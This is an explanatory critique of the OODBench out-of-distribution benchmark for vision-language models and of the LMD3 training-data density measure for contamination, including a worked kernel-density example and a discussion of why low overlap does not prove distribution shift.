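Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to extend evidence from open training data to models whose data is secret. Their benchmark, *OODBench*, tests models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. The images come from four existing collections of everyday and street scenes.

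The items were selected using CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that relate images to text. An object in the picture counts as out-of-distribution for a model if the model gives the object's name a low score or ranks the name of something else higher. If this happens with only one of the two models, the item goes into the simple set, and if it happens with both, into the hard set. Items that neither model flags serve as in-distribution data. People then inspected samples of the result.

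The argument that these items are out-of-distribution starts with open models. Lin and colleagues built a companion set from training images by the same rules and searched the models' training data for matching image-text pairs. For model m, the overlap rate is

rₘ = matched pairs / all pairs in the companion set

They call the set out-of-distribution for a model if the upper confidence limit on this rate is at most 5%. In their example, 49 of 50 models meet this condition, from which they infer that at least 89% of comparable models would meet it. Because a statistical test showed no meaningful difference between the distributions of the companion set and the benchmark, they extend the conclusion to the benchmark.

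For closed models, they rely on accuracy. A selection of their results, in per cent:

| Model | In-distribution | Simple set | Hard set | Drop to hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79 | 64.54 | 63.22 | 21.57 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.67 | 73.01 | 66.77 | 23.90 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 | 33.17 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 | 27.58 |
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 | 26.82 |

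Gemini and GPT-4o lose about as much performance as the open models. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is "statistically verifiable OOD data" for modern models of this kind.

### Why low overlap is not enough

The argument fails because two distributions can be the same even when their samples have little overlap. If someone shuffles a billion photographs and sets aside 20,000 for a test, the test shares no photographs with the rest but is still in-distribution. An overlap rate near zero shows at most that the items are out-of-example.

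Lin and colleagues' comparison illustrates that sharing few images is not evidence of a different distribution. The companion set and the benchmark come from the training and validation parts of image collections, which normally have no images in common. Yet the researchers report that the two sets have practically the same distribution.

The 89% figure is also doubtful because the calculation treats the 50 models as independent. Developers of open models often use the same public image collections, so the 50 models may represent far fewer separate training sets. Closed models are also not a random sample from that group.

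A simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy is that these items are difficult. Two models had trouble with them, so other models probably will too. For example, a bicycle half hidden behind a van in a photograph of a busy street is hard to spot, even though such street scenes are common on the web. *MMDT* had a similar problem, because it kept only altered images that other models had got wrong.

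Lin and colleagues also tried using between one and four models to select the items. They took lower accuracy as a sign that a set was closer to the true out-of-distribution data, and settled on two models partly because the tested models did worst on the resulting set. This makes the reasoning partly circular, so low accuracy on that set is weak evidence that the data is out-of-distribution.

Their underlying idea is still plausible, because captions usually mention the main subject of a picture. A model may therefore see many half-hidden bicycles in training without ever seeing the word "bicycle" next to them. To support this, the researchers could count how often captions in an open collection mention background objects. They could also show people the same pictures to measure how much of the drop comes from poor visibility.

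Part of the drop may come from how the models were prompted rather than from unfamiliar images. When Lin and colleagues told the models to analyse the picture step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose from 63.54% to 73.45%, and InternVL2-8B's from 59.05% to 69.26%. The images and the models' training were unchanged, so these models could handle more of the items than they first got right. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy.

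### Measuring how densely a corpus covers a question

A better measure would show how much of the training data resembles a test item, even if no item matches it exactly. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, estimate this density for text. A separate model represents the meaning of each training text and each test question as an embedding. For a question q and n training texts,

density(q) = (1/n) · Σ K(xᵢ, q)

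The function K, called a kernel, is largest when a training text xᵢ has the same embedding as the question, and it shrinks as the distance d between them grows. With one common choice, the Gaussian kernel,

K = exp( −d² / (2h²) )

The bandwidth h determines how far a text can be from a question and still add noticeably to the density. Suppose a corpus has three texts, at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 from a question. With h = 0.5, they contribute 0.92, 0.61 and 0.06, which average to a density of 0.53. With h = 0.1, only the nearest text contributes noticeably, and the density is 0.05. A small bandwidth is therefore good for finding near-copies, and a larger one for measuring how well a corpus covers a topic.

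Kirchenbauer and colleagues deliberately contaminated a model to check that density responds to relevant training data. They took 1,000 test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and had each one paraphrased three times. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 other questions, varying how many paraphrases of each test question they mixed in and sometimes adding an exact copy.

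The model's accuracy on the leaked questions rose as more paraphrases of them were added to the training data, and exact copies raised it further. Density also rose, and it predicted accuracy on individual questions even though its calculation used neither the model's outputs nor the correct answers.

Results were weaker for ordinary pretraining. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided a deduplicated version of The Pile into 3.5 billion short passages and compared density with the perplexity of a Pythia model trained on it. They could not compute every distance, so they used the 1,000 nearest passages and a random sample of 10,000 others. For passages taken from The Pile, perplexity fell clearly as the density of the nearest passages rose. When density was estimated from the random sample alone, perplexity tended to rise slightly with density. They suggest that a text moderately similar to many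 random passages may not be close to any particular passage.

The random sample also dominates the combined density, because the formula weights each part by the number of passages it represents, and the other part represents only 1,000 of the 3.5 billion. Someone who looked only at the combined figure would miss most of the useful information.

For the MMLU questions, which were not taken from the corpus, density had no reliable link to the perplexity of the question text in the researchers' regression, but the perplexity of the right answer fell slightly as density rose. Perplexity showed a clearer trend with the average distance to the nearest passages than with density, for both questions and answers. This supports the idea that nearby training text helps, but the effect is small and depends on how one measures nearness. Lower perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

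Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that leaked test questions probably don't invalidate the benchmark scores of models with about 7 billion parameters. They found that it takes many repetitions to inflate scores drastically. This is a reason not to dismiss a score merely because contamination is possible. But the experiment covered one model of this size and up to four versions of each leaked question, so it provides little evidence about larger models or about developers who train on many more variants.

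The same approach could improve on OODBench's overlap rate. For a model trained on an open image collection, researchers could count the captioned pictures close to each benchmark item, then compare the model's accuracy on items with many close pictures and items with few, choosing items that people find equally easy. If accuracy were lower on the items with few, unfamiliarity would be a more convincing explanation for the errors. Researchers can't do this for Gemini or GPT-4o because their training data is secret.

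Even with an open corpus, a density estimate depends on which texts the embeddings place close together. A request to add 35 and 48 in base 9 would probably lie close to thousands of ordinary addition problems, because it shares nearly all its words and numbers with them. A reader of the estimate could then conclude that the corpus covers base-9 arithmetic well, even if it has almost no examples of carrying at nine.
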